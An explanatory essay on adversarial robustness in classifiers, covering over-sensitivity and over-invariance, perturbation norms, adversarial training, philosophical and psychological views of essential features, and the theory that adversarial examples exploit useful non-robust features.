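# Surface changes and essential changes: what should and should not alter a classifier's judgement

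## Two ways a classifier can go wrong when its input changes

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns one answer from a fixed list. It can go wrong by changing its answer after a change to the input that should not affect the answer, or by keeping the same answer after a change that should.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the image classifier GoogLeNet a photograph of a panda, which it classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. They then shifted the pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, each in a direction chosen to increase the network's error. The two versions look the same to a human, but the network classified the second as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Both confidence figures appear in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for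 radiologists that reprints the picture. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, produced the opposite error by changing 20 pixels of a handwritten 3. Human readers saw the result as a 5, but classifiers built to withstand small changes still classified it as a 3.

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel if the picture is grey and three if it is in colour. The handwritten 3 comes from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images measuring 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 numbers between 0 (no ink) and 1 (full ink). Every image has a label, the answer that the collection's makers consider correct. Engineers train a classifier by adjusting its internal settings until its answers agree with the labels on one part of the collection. They then count how often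 it is right on the test set, a part kept out of the training. A perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between an input and an altered version of it. Since an ordinary test set holds only unaltered images, a classifier can score 99% on it and still fail on versions of the same images that differ in a few pixels.

### The labelling oracle and the two definitions

An altered image does not come with a label, so judging a classifier's answer requires some way to define the correct one. Tramèr and colleagues assume a labelling oracle, O, an imaginary function that returns the correct answer for every possible input. For digits, O returns one of the ten numerals, or the symbol ⊥ if the input has no valid label, as with a picture of a shoe or grey static.

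Nobody can write O as a program for a task like this, so in practice a group of people stands in for it. Tramèr and colleagues showed digits to 40 people and accepted a new label when at least 70% of them agreed on it. For unaltered digits, all the judges agreed on 98 of 100 images, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two. But the judges reached no consensus on some altered digits, and the threshold alone cannot show whether such an image is an ambiguous digit or not a digit at all. Artificial problems avoid this difficulty because a formula can serve as the oracle. In *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026), a mathematical study, the correct answer depends on one direction in the space of inputs, and the changes that preserve the answer are exactly those at right angles to that direction.

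Here f(x) is the classifier's answer to an input x, and x* is the altered version of x. Both definitions start with an input the classifier gets right, so f(x) = O(x).

- Over-sensitivity: f(x*) ≠ f(x) while O(x*) = O(x).
- Over-invariance: f(x*) = f(x) while O(x*) ≠ O(x), and O(x*) is a valid label rather than ⊥.

A surface change to an input leaves its correct label the same, while an essential change gives it a different valid label, even if only a few pixels change. When a classifier f labels an input x correctly, it can still mislabel the changed input x* in two ways. Over-sensitivity means that the classifier's output changes after a surface change, so f(x*) ≠ f(x) = O(x) = O(x*), where O gives the correct label. Over-invariance means that its output stays the same after an essential change, so f(x*) = f(x) = O(x) ≠ O(x*).

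| | Prediction stays: f(x*) = f(x) | Prediction changes: f(x*) ≠ f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer stays: O(x*) = O(x) | Right | Over-sensitivity |
| Correct answer changes: O(x*) ≠ O(x) | Over-invariance | Right only if f(x*) = O(x*) |

The condition in the last cell matters because a classifier can change its answer when it should and still be wrong, for example by answering 8 when the 3 turns into a 5. Neither definition covers that mistake, so a tester who only counts how often predictions change will count it as correct.

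Both definitions require the classifier to be right about the original input. If it mistakes a 3 for an 8, its answer may stay the same under many surface changes and still be useless, and an edit that turns the 3 into an 8 would make the unchanged answer correct. Tramèr and colleagues also limit the size of the change in both definitions. Without a limit, any ordinary 5 that the classifier mistakes for a 3 would count as an altered version of every 3 in the collection, and over-invariance would mean the same thing as error.

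Excluding ⊥ also leaves out another kind of mistake. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered small photographs so heavily that they looked like coloured noise, while steering each alteration so that the classifier kept its original answer with nearly full confidence. If people can no longer tell what such a picture shows, the classifier should output "no valid label", but no other label has become correct, so the mistake does not count as over-invariance. The evidence that people cannot tell is still thin. Borji ran a pilot with five participants and otherwise relied on stand-ins for human judgement, such as a second network, whose accuracy on the most heavily altered images fell to 48.5%.

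A classifier can avoid one of these failures entirely and still be completely subject to the other. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) give the example of a classifier that returns the same answer for every input. It is never over-sensitive, because no perturbation can change its answer. But it is over-invariant, because any essential change to an input it classifies correctly makes that unchanged answer wrong. Such a classifier is useless, but it shows why measuring stability cannot establish whether a classifier responds to what matters.

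The definitions also apply to text. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested a language model that judges whether two questions ask the same thing. The model correctly matched two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems. When they replaced "digital" with "digitized" in one question, the model no longer judged the pair a match. When they instead replaced "difference" with "sameness", which reverses what the question asks, the model still judged the pair a match, and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%.

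Researchers use several pairs of terms. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish sensitivity-based from invariance-based adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a model err. Jacobsen and colleagues call the first kind "perturbation-based". Other work on language uses "over-sensitive" and "over-stable", and Chen and colleagues use "fickle" and "obstinate". Most of these terms describe the altered input, whereas over-sensitivity and over-invariance are faults in the classifier that the input reveals.

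### Measuring the size of a change

Most research on over-sensitivity covers only small perturbations. Their size is usually measured with a norm, a formula that turns a list of pixel differences into a single number. For example, if a three-pixel image changes from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), the differences are 0, +0.3 and −0.4.

The ℓ0 size is the number of pixels that changed, here 2. (ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, though the literature treats it as one.) The ℓ2 size is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences: √(0 + 0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any one pixel, here 0.4.

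The three measures can disagree about which of two changes is the larger. Alter the same image to (0.5, 0.8, 0.6) instead, so that every pixel moves by 0.3:

| Altered image | Differences | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) | 0, +0.3, −0.4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| (0.5, 0.8, 0.6) | +0.3, +0.3, −0.3 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.3 |

The second alteration is larger by ℓ0 and ℓ2 but smaller by ℓ∞. A perturbation is norm-bounded if its size under the chosen measure stays within a fixed limit, ε. The panda's perturbation has an ℓ∞ size of 0.007 but covers nearly the whole picture, while the change from a handwritten 3 to a 5 has an ℓ0 size of only 20 but may take each of those pixels from white to black.

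### Adversarial training and certified robustness

Engineers have two main ways of making a classifier keep its answer under norm-bounded perturbations. One is adversarial training, in which they search for perturbations within the limit that make the model err, then train it on the altered inputs with the original labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this for a digit classifier, and its error rate on the attack they used fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The method carries no guarantee, because the search for the worst perturbation is only approximate and a better search may find an error that the first one missed (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026).

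Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the answer. One method uses a network whose scores cannot change faster than a known rate, L, as its input changes. If the top score exceeds the second by m, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below m/(√2 × L) can change the answer. With L = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.2, this limit is just under 0.5. It is a lower bound, so the nearest input that changes the answer may be farther away.

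Such models are usually compared by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly both unaltered and under perturbations up to ε. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using one common limit (ℓ∞ of 8/255) that allows each colour value to change by about 3% of its range. The most robust model was right on 93.6% of the unaltered images and on 75.28% under attack. Over-sensitivity to small changes therefore remains a problem even for models trained specifically against it.

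### The assumption that a small change is a surface change

Adversarial training keeps the original label on the altered image, and robust accuracy counts any other prediction as an error. Both make sense only if every perturbation within the limit is a surface change. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which gave adversarial examples their name, states this assumption: "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". It later says, more cautiously, that imperceptibly tiny perturbations do not normally change the class.

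When human judgement determines the correct answer, a change that nobody can see is very unlikely to alter it. But the norm of a change need not match how visible the change is to people. Goodfellow and colleagues first justified their limit on the norm by the precision of the image, arguing that a classifier should not respond to differences too small for the camera or the file to record. For MNIST, they then allowed each pixel to change by 0.25, which is plainly visible, and justified this instead by the fact that people can still read the digits.

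A perturbation that moves all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.25 has an ℓ2 size of 0.25 × √784 = 7, yet leaves the digit readable. The edit that turned the 3 into a 5 changed 20 pixels, each by at most 1, so its ℓ2 size is at most √20, or about 4.5. Any ℓ2 limit that allows the perturbation therefore also allows the edit that changes the digit.

For text, the assumption is that replacing a word with a synonym preserves the meaning, and this can fail too. Chen and colleagues give the example of "the whole race of human kind", in which a program that looks up synonyms may replace "race" with "competition". They add that human judges in earlier studies found that such swaps kept the meaning and the label most of the time. The assumption is a fair rule of thumb, but neither adversarial training nor robust accuracy allows for the exceptions.

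When an exception occurs, the scoring goes wrong. A model that classifies the altered 3 as a 5 is right, but robust accuracy counts its answer as a failure if the limit is wide enough to include that image. Certification has a stricter form of the same weakness. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, because the proof doesn't use the true answer. This does no harm when ε is too small to allow an essential change, since the proof then covers only surface changes. But if ε does allow one, the certificate for a correctly classified image amounts to a proof of over-invariance.

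## What makes a feature essential

An essential change alters the correct answer, so a tester has to know which features of an input the answer depends on. "Essential" also has two older meanings. Philosophers use it for a feature that makes a thing the kind of thing it is, and psychologists use it for a feature that people believe does this. The same feature often fits all three meanings, but when it doesn't, a tester who confuses the meanings will mark correct answers as errors.

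### Kinds, beliefs and questions

John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), distinguished two sorts of essence. The real essence of gold is the inner arrangement of tiny parts that gives it its colour, weight and softness. Its nominal essence is the set of properties people attach to the word "gold", such as being yellow, heavy and easy to hammer flat. Locke thought people sort things by nominal essences, since nobody knew the real ones.

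In the 1970s Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke argued that real essence matters to the words for natural kinds, which are kinds that occur without human intervention, such as gold, water and tigers. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but is made of another compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. On the usual reading of Putnam, this liquid was not water even before chemists could tell the two apart. A feature like the chemical structure of water is kind-making, meaning that it determines what a thing is whether or not anybody knows about it.

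Psychological essentialism, a term that Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony introduced in 1989, is the claim that people treat things as if they had essences. Someone may be sure that something inside a tiger makes it a tiger but have no idea what that something is. In *The Essential Child* (2003), Susan Gelman gathered evidence that children already think this way. People can also be wrong to believe that a category has a hidden nature.

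A feature is answer-settling if changing it changes the correct answer to a stated question. The number of wheels in a picture settles the answer to "How many wheels are there?", even though a car that has lost a wheel is still a car. This meaning requires a question, but no theory of kinds or of what people believe about them.

### Raccoons, skunks and tyres

In 1989 the psychologist Frank Keil published experiments on how children judge things whose appearance changes. JoVE, a journal of filmed experiments, describes the best-known story, in which a raccoon is gradually made to look just like a skunk. It ends up black with a white stripe, and implanted glands make it smell like a skunk too. Keil asked the children whether the animal was now a raccoon or a skunk. He told similar stories about artefacts, which are things people make for a purpose. In one, a tyre becomes a shoe. In JoVE's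 version of the task, a child scores 3 for saying that the thing is still the same kind of thing, 2 for being unsure and 1 for saying that it has changed.

Keil's children were between five and ten years old. Asplin (1998) reports in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects* that the kindergarteners tended to say the animal had changed, while the fourth-graders said it was still what it had been. Children of all ages accepted that the artefacts had changed.

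Asplin then repeated the experiment with 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults. The seven-year-olds usually said that everything had changed, and that the altered animals would have young that looked like their new selves. Ten-year-olds and adults often said that the animals and plants had kept their kind and would have young like their old selves. Asplin also included unfamiliar animals, such as the hoatzin, a bird that surgeons in the story made to look like a goose. Participants treated these the same way as raccoons, so the older ones were probably applying a general rule about living things. Some participants gave a mixed answer that fits no simple theory. They said that the animal had become something else but that its offspring would look like the original.

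The age at which children start to look past appearances depends on the task. *To Be or Not to Be* (Girgis, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which four-year-olds said that a dog is still a dog after its appearance changes, but not after it loses its blood and bones. The children in Asplin's study who went by looks were three years older. The results may differ because Keil's stories offer a second animal for the first to turn into, which makes "it changed" an easier answer.

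Girgis and colleagues tested 189 children and adults on objects that had been cut, crushed, melted or emptied of their insides. They asked whether each result was, for example, an apple or not an apple, and reasoned that if an object kept its name, the property it had lost was not essential. Participants judged foods differently from other things, and older participants also judged natural foods, such as apples, differently from processed ones, such as bread. Judgements about artefacts do not follow one rule either. In another study that Girgis and colleagues cite, six- and seven-year-olds said that an envelope in pieces was still an envelope because somebody had made it to be one, while four- and five-year-olds said that it wasn't, because nobody could use it any more.

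All of these studies measure believed essences. They show what people of a given age will count as the same kind of thing after hearing its history. The history matters because a child who saw only the final picture would have no reason to say "raccoon".

### Resemblance and membership

The human judges in a labelling oracle may rely on more than what an input resembles. Rips (1989), in *Similarity, typicality, and categorization*, argued against the theory that an object belongs to a category if it is similar enough to the members people already know. In one of his stories, a bird-like creature comes into contact with toxic waste and turns into something that looks and acts like an insect. It still mates with one of its original kind, and their young are bird-like. Readers judged the creature to be more typical of an insect but slightly more likely to be a bird. On a scale from 1 for the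 original kind to 10 for the new one, the mean ratings were roughly 7.1 for typicality and 4.5 for membership.

Rips found a similar split in a case without any hidden nature. He asked people to imagine a round object three inches across, halfway in size between a US quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of. Thibaut and Dupont (1997), in *Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments*, report that 63% of the people who classified the object chose the pizza, while 69% of those who judged similarity found it more similar to the quarter. Pizzas vary in size, but the law fixes the diameter of a quarter, so a three-inch object cannot be one.

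The finding was fragile. Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the experiment, and 67% of their participants classified the object as the more variable thing, but the similarity judgements split evenly. When they added that the object was silver-coloured, as quarters typically are, 77% classified it as the quarter, even though its diameter ruled that out.

Thibaut and Dupont tried to separate the two sorts of feature more cleanly. They taught 22 students to sort invented shapes into two categories. The arrangement of four "legs" always distinguished the categories, while a conspicuous upper part appeared on only some members of each. The students then saw new shapes that combined the legs of one category with the upper part of the other. Of the 11 students who had never seen an upper part in the wrong category, 10 classified the new shapes by their legs but called them more similar to the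 category that shared their upper part. Only 2 of the 11 who had seen such exceptions during training did the same. Thibaut and Dupont conclude that people compare things in the same way when they classify them and when they judge their similarity, but use different features.

Hampton (2000), in *The Role of Similarity in Natural Categorization*, points out that Rips, in his study of the transformation stories, asked each reader about similarity, typicality and membership one after another. People who get three questions in a row tend to assume that each calls for a different answer. When Hampton and Zachary Estes gave the questions to separate groups, the split between the judgements disappeared, and most readers put the creature in whichever category it had come to resemble. The split came back when the same readers answered both questions.

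Individual answers were split, which explains why Rips's membership ratings lay so near the middle of the scale. Among 32 students who answered both questions, 20 kept the mutated animals in their original category and 12 moved them to the new one. Among another 32, who judged only membership, 19 consistently went by appearance and behaviour, and only 8 followed any essentialist pattern. In a further experiment, 46 students chose a category before and after each change. After the change, they chose the new category 84% of the time, and a group whose stories left out the offspring chose it 95% of the time.

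The disagreement is about which underlying facts count, since only 2 of the 12 students who moved the mutated animals confined their reasons to appearance and behaviour. The rest sometimes mentioned offspring or the cause of the change, and some seem to have inferred that an animal that behaves so differently must also have changed inside.

This is awkward for a labelling oracle. Under the 70% threshold that Tramèr and colleagues used, a vote of 20 to 12 (62.5%) would leave the mutated bird with no label, while the 84% in the later experiment would label it an insect.

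### What people call water

Even for water, the standard example of a kind with a hidden structure, people do not judge by that structure alone. Malt (1994), in *Water Is Not H2O*, ran four experiments with 159 undergraduates. She asked how much H2O they thought various liquids contained, including some that people don't call water. Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020), in *Water is and is not H2O*, quote her finding that participants thought tea contained more H2O (91%) than salt water (83%), even though people don't call tea water. Malt's other results suggest that a liquid's use, location and source also affect whether people regard it as water.

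A defender of essences can reply that tea is water with something added, and that English merely has a more useful word for it. Malt's evidence would then be about naming rather than about the kind itself. The reply is reasonable, but it does little to help someone who labels data, because a label is a name. The philosophical paper *Water is not H2O*, which shares its title with Malt's, makes a related point against Putnam's followers. They assume that the kinds ordinary speakers recognise match those of chemists, and without that assumption chemistry could not reveal what the ordinary word covers.

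Tobia and colleagues gave 600 people online either the Twin Earth story or a parallel story about gold or tigers. Each story described something that lacked the kind's usual inner structure, and participants chose whether it was a member of the kind, was not a member, or was a member in one sense but ultimately not in another. The table shows the choices of participants who passed two comprehension checks and read about something with the normal outward properties.

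| Kind | Member in one sense, not in another | Simply a member | Simply not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

The answer philosophers had long taken for granted, "simply not a member", came second for all three. When the liquid also lacked the outward properties of water, 81% chose that answer. Tobia and colleagues conclude that people apply two criteria to natural kinds, one for outward properties and one for inner structure, and that the two conflict in the Twin Earth case.

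The choices alone probably don't support a conclusion this strong. As Tobia and colleagues themselves point out, the two-sense statement may attract anyone who thinks the case is borderline, just as a person might say that a man of 5 feet 11 is tall in a sense and not tall in a sense. When they asked for separate ratings of the two halves of the statement on a scale of 1 to 7, the means were 4.73 for "is" and 4.39 for "is not", both slightly above the midpoint of 4.

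Their evidence on context is more useful to a tester. They described a laboratory's genetically modified fish, identical to salmon in every outward respect, and asked people whether it was salmon. People who read that the fish was for sale at a farmers' market agreed more readily than people who read that it was for scientific testing. The fish and the wording of the statement were the same in both versions, and only the purpose of asking differed. The result held for 150 people online and for 193 graduate students, most of them at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, so carelessness is unlikely to explain it.

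### Four hard cases

Suppose somebody photographs Keil's raccoon after the operation. The picture shows a black animal with a white stripe, but not its ancestry or its genes. If its kind depends on either of those, the right label is "raccoon", and a classifier that answers "skunk" is over-sensitive to the surgery. But a photograph of a real skunk could have exactly the same pixel values. The oracle O and the classifier f both take only those values as input, so each must give the two animals the same label, which will be wrong for one of them however much the classifier is trained.

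The difficulty goes away once the tester states a question that can be answered from the input. If the question is "Which animal does this picture look like?", the answer is "skunk" in both cases, and the surgery was an essential change. The photograph is not enough to answer "What kind of animal were its parents?", but the tester could attach the animal's history as text, much as Keil told it to the children. The surgery would then be a surface change, because the text reveals the answer. Whether the surgery is an essential or a surface change therefore depends on what the tester asks and what the classifier receives.

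A picture of a dog with a fifth leg added is a counterfactual image, one that shows a familiar thing with a single feature altered against expectation. Everything relevant is visible, so hidden facts aren't a problem here. The leg is inessential in both the philosophers' and the psychologists' sense, since anyone who accepts that a raccoon is still a raccoon after a complete change of appearance will surely accept that a dog with an extra leg is still a dog. That is the right verdict for the question "What animal is this?" But for "How many legs does it have?" the leg is all that matters, and a classifier that still answers "four", as some current models do, is over-invariant. A tester who had sorted edits into surface and essential in advance, by asking what makes a dog a dog, would have classed the extra leg as a surface change and counted "four" as a success.

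Nothing comparable to genes determines which digit a handwritten shape is. Suppose someone redraws a 3 in small steps until it becomes a 5, and a tester labels each image only if at least 70% of 40 judges, or 28, agree on the digit. If 20 judges see a 3 and 20 see a 5, the image gets no label, so the change from a clear 3 to this shape is neither a surface change nor an essential one. If 27 judges see a 5, the image still gets no label, but with one more vote the change from the clear 3 becomes essential. The tester chooses the threshold, and nothing in the drawing corresponds to it.

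Hampton distinguishes two ways a patient can be a borderline case of a disease: the illness may be only a loose cluster of symptoms, or it may have a known cause but unclear tests for that cause. The halfway digit is borderline in the first way if the question is "Which digit does this look like?", since readers could know everything about the image and still disagree. If the question is "Which digit did the writer mean?", there may be a definite answer that the writer knows but the image doesn't show. Since neither digit is the correct answer to the question about appearance, a tester can drop such images or ask the classifier to predict how the readers' votes will divide.

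Whether a feature is essential depends on the question the classifier has to answer. Take an invented film review, "The best thing about this film is that it ends." Replacing "that" with "how" turns the sarcasm into praise. The edit is essential if the question is "Is the review positive or negative?", but it is a surface change if the question is "Does the review mention the ending?" It would be odd to call the word "that" inherently negative, since it is harmless in nearly every other review. It settles the answer here only together with the rest of the sentence and a reader who recognises the sarcasm. Judges who read the first version literally would choose a different correct answer, so a tester needs to say whose reading counts.

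A theory of kinds does not help the tester score the classifier in any of these cases, and in the case of the dog it leads to the wrong score. The tester can instead ask which features settle the answer to a stated question. This works even when the tester finds that the input does not contain the answer or that the judges do not have one.

As it stands, the question "What animal is this?" leaves open whether ancestry or appearance counts. Somebody must decide that to answer it for the raccoon, which seems to bring essences back in, and the salmon study shows that people decide differently depending on why they think someone is asking. But the tester can make the decision in advance, by telling the judges to go by the picture alone or by taking the labels from a genetic test. The instructions to the judges are then part of the question, so changing them changes the test.

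### What the definition gives up

Kind-making features explain a thing's other properties. The structure of water explains its boiling point and what dissolves in it. The fifth leg in the picture explains only the number of legs. People also use categories to make inferences. Lupyan (2026), in *Categorization*, notes that someone who classes an object as an apple can infer how it will taste and that it will bruise if dropped. A classifier might correctly label an apple after every edit in a test yet support none of these inferences, and a test that checks only the label would not detect this.

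Tying the correct answer to human judges also makes it hard to say that the judges are wrong. People once classed whales as fish because of their shape and habitat, and biologists reclassified them after learning more about how whales breathe and suckle their young. If a panel from before that discovery had labelled the pictures, "fish" would have been the correct answer and a classifier that output "mammal" would have failed. A tester can avoid this by basing the labels on anatomy or genetics instead of a vote, but the correct label may then depend on something the photograph does not show.

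The definition also applies equally to all questions. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, realists about natural kinds hold that categories such as "dog" and "water" are more useful than arbitrary ones such as "round and green things", because they follow real similarities and so support sound inferences. But a feature can settle the answer to a question about either kind of category, so the definition does not favour "dog" over "round and green". A model could therefore pass a well-made test on a question that nobody has reason to ask. Nor can its score on one question be assumed to carry over to another without testing both, since a classifier that reliably recognises dogs may still miscount their legs.

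## Why surface changes alter a model's answer

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that changes too small for people to see could make an image network give a wrong answer. The altered images often misled other networks too, even ones with a different design or different training images, so the cause was unlikely to be a flaw in one network. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simple cause. They argued that a network responds to small changes in its inputs much as a weighted sum would, and in such a sum many tiny changes can add up to a large one.

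### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a classifier has to tell finches from wrens in greyscale photographs of 100 by 100 pixels. The finches happened to be photographed in slightly better light, so pixel brightness averages 0.51 in finch pictures and 0.49 in wren pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1. For simplicity, assume each pixel varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 0.1. Guessing "finch" whenever a single pixel is brighter than 0.5 is then right only about 54% of the time.

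A linear classifier can use all 10,000 pixels by subtracting 0.5 from each value, adding up the results and labelling the picture "finch" if the total is positive. A finch picture scores 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 on average. The random variations mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. The classifier is therefore practically never wrong on ordinary photographs.

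Darkening every pixel of a finch picture by 0.02 lowers the total by 10,000 × 0.02 = 200, from about +100 to about −100, the score of a typical wren. Anyone looking at the picture would still see a finch. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.02 at random, the total typically shifts by only 0.02 × √10,000 = 2, and the answer stays the same. The two perturbations have the same ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes, but only the first moves every pixel in the direction that lowers the score. In a real network, some weights are positive and others negative, so the harmful perturbation brightens some pixels and darkens others, and looks like faint static.

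Methods that follow a network's local slope find errors, which supports the linear account. But Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, point out that some adversarial examples do not fit a linear approximation of the network, and that less linear networks are no harder to mislead. The linear account also does not explain why training would give weight to such faint differences.

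One explanation was overfitting, in which a network learns chance patterns in its training images that do not recur in new ones, and adversarial perturbations exploit those patterns. The bird example suggests another. The light predicts the species even in new photographs from the same source, so training rewards a classifier for using it.

### Useful features that small changes can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues developed this second answer into a theory. They define a feature, f, as any function that computes a number from an image, scaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. The label y is +1 for one class (finch) and −1 for the other (wren). E is the average over the data, and δ is any perturbation within the permitted limit.

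- A feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] is greater than zero, so that it tends to have the same sign as the label.
- A useful feature is robust if the average stays above zero when each image receives the perturbation that hurts the feature most: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.
- A useful feature is non-robust if it fails that second test.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that, for linear features, the second average is the first minus a penalty. When changes are limited to an ℓ∞ size of ε, the penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, divided by the feature's overall spread (its root mean square before scaling).

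The total brightness of the bird pictures has a spread of about 100.5, so its usefulness is 100/100.5 and its penalty, for ε = 0.02, is 200/100.5. Suppose the birds also have a small patch on the breast, with an average brightness of 0.8 in finches and 0.2 in wrens, and again a standard deviation of 0.1. The patch's spread is 0.316, and the perturbation can shift its average brightness by at most 0.02.

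| Feature | Usefulness | Penalty | Usefulness under the worst perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total brightness | 0.995 | 1.990 | −0.995 |
| Breast patch | 0.949 | 0.063 | 0.885 |

Under the worst perturbation, total brightness indicates the wrong species as reliably as it indicated the right one before. Standard training still favours brightness, because it selects features only by how well they predict the species in unaltered images, where brightness is slightly better than the patch. Adversarial training selects features by how well they predict under the worst perturbation, as shown in the last column, so it favours the patch.

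### A training set without the non-robust features

If the theory is right, removing non-robust features from the training images should produce a more robust classifier without any adversarial training. Nobody can pick out and delete these features by hand, so Ilyas and colleagues used a network to select the robust ones. They trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 and treated the values in its last layer before the answer as a list of robust features. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same values in that layer. They then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. Its other features came from the unrelated image, so on average they had nothing to do with the label.

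They trained a new network normally on these images and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. As a control, they repeated the procedure using a standard network to select the features. The limits below are measured in the ℓ2 norm.

| Training | Unaltered images | Under attack, ε = 0.25 | Under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
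| Standard, images with robust features only | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing the data alone raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.49% to 48.20%. The control network shows that the rebuilding procedure does not produce this gain by itself. Vulnerability therefore depends on what the training images contain as well as on how engineers train the network. The new network still resists attacks much less well than the adversarially trained one used to select its features. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the usual drop in accuracy on unseen images and partly to the difference between the rebuilt pictures and normal ones.

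Ilyas and colleagues got the same result when the second network had a different design from the first, so the rebuilt images must carry something more general than one network's settings. This answers the possible objection that the images only transfer the first network's settings to the second. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their method resembles distillation, in which engineers train one network to imitate another.

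### A training set with labels that look wrong

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify normal images. Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class at random for each training image, altered the image very slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and then labelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled, with one dog labelled "cat" and the next labelled "ship". Only the slight alterations link the images to their labels in a systematic way.

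A network trained on this collection still classified 63.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The experiment also worked on a version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, that Ilyas and colleagues had reduced to nine broad animal groups.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
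| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row gives the strongest evidence. Every class received one fixed replacement label, so all the CIFAR-10 dogs were labelled "frog" and all the frogs were labelled "horse". A network that learned only from the visible content would classify a normal dog as a frog and score close to zero on normal images. This network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal from the perturbations.

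This result strongly suggests that adversarial perturbations exploit more than chance patterns in the training images, since chance patterns would not help a second network to classify pictures that neither network had seen. It also suggests that perturbations made for one network can mislead another because different networks trained on similar data find many of the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on altered images from the last kind of collection. The designs that learned most from these images were also misled most often by perturbations made for the original network.

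Ilyas and colleagues analyse this mismatch using a theoretical model of two overlapping clouds of data points, each of which may be wide in some directions and narrow in others. A step of fixed ℓ2 size along a narrow direction is small in pixel terms but large compared with how much the data vary in that direction. In this model, a classifier is least vulnerable when the clouds are equally wide in every direction. The researchers conclude that humans choose what counts as a small change, which is why they call adversarial examples a "human" phenomenon.

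### What the replies disputed

In one of a set of replies published by the online journal *Distill* in August 2019, Goh looked for non-robust features in a simple case, the linear separation of trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. He examined the main directions of variation in the images one at a time and found that the directions with the finest detail were less useful and less robust. No single direction was clearly both useful and non-robust, but he could build such a feature by adding together many weak ones, much as the finch classifier adds up pixels.

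But he could also build a useful, non-robust feature by mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. In the bird example, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels is unrelated to the species. Giving it equal weight with the breast patch produces a feature with a usefulness of 0.67 on normal images and about −13.5 under the worst perturbation, which meets the definition. However, this feature is useful only because it includes the patch, and the pixel differences cause all of its fragility.

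Goh concluded that the definition was flawed. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that it allows such mixtures but replied that their second experiment rules out mixtures as the main explanation. If the perturbations had altered only the useless part of each mixture, the useful part would have stayed attached to the wrong label, and the network would have failed on normal images. This argument works when the replacement labels are fixed but is weaker when they are random, because the perturbations may have slightly strengthened some robust features as well. Goh found in a separate reply that this effect could account for a small part of the accuracy.

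Preetum Nakkiran's reply showed another limit of the theory. Ilyas and colleagues report that he constructed adversarial examples that do not carry over to other networks, and that a network trained on them does not learn to classify normal images. Those perturbations apparently contain no useful features. Ilyas and colleagues agree that adversarial examples can have other causes, but claim that useful non-robust features are enough to make a standard network vulnerable.

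Another contribution to the discussion described naturally occurring features that people cannot see. Researchers had filtered photographs to keep only the finest detail, which looks plain grey to a person. Networks trained and tested on these pictures still classified half of them correctly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The same contribution presented adversarial examples as one case of a wider problem, in which a network relies on superficial regularities and fails when they change. Adversarial training does not remove the problem, since it can leave a network relying on other regularities. In one comparison, it made a network more stable against changes in fine detail but lowered its accuracy on pictures with artificial fog from 85.7% to 55.3%.

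### Whiskers and noses

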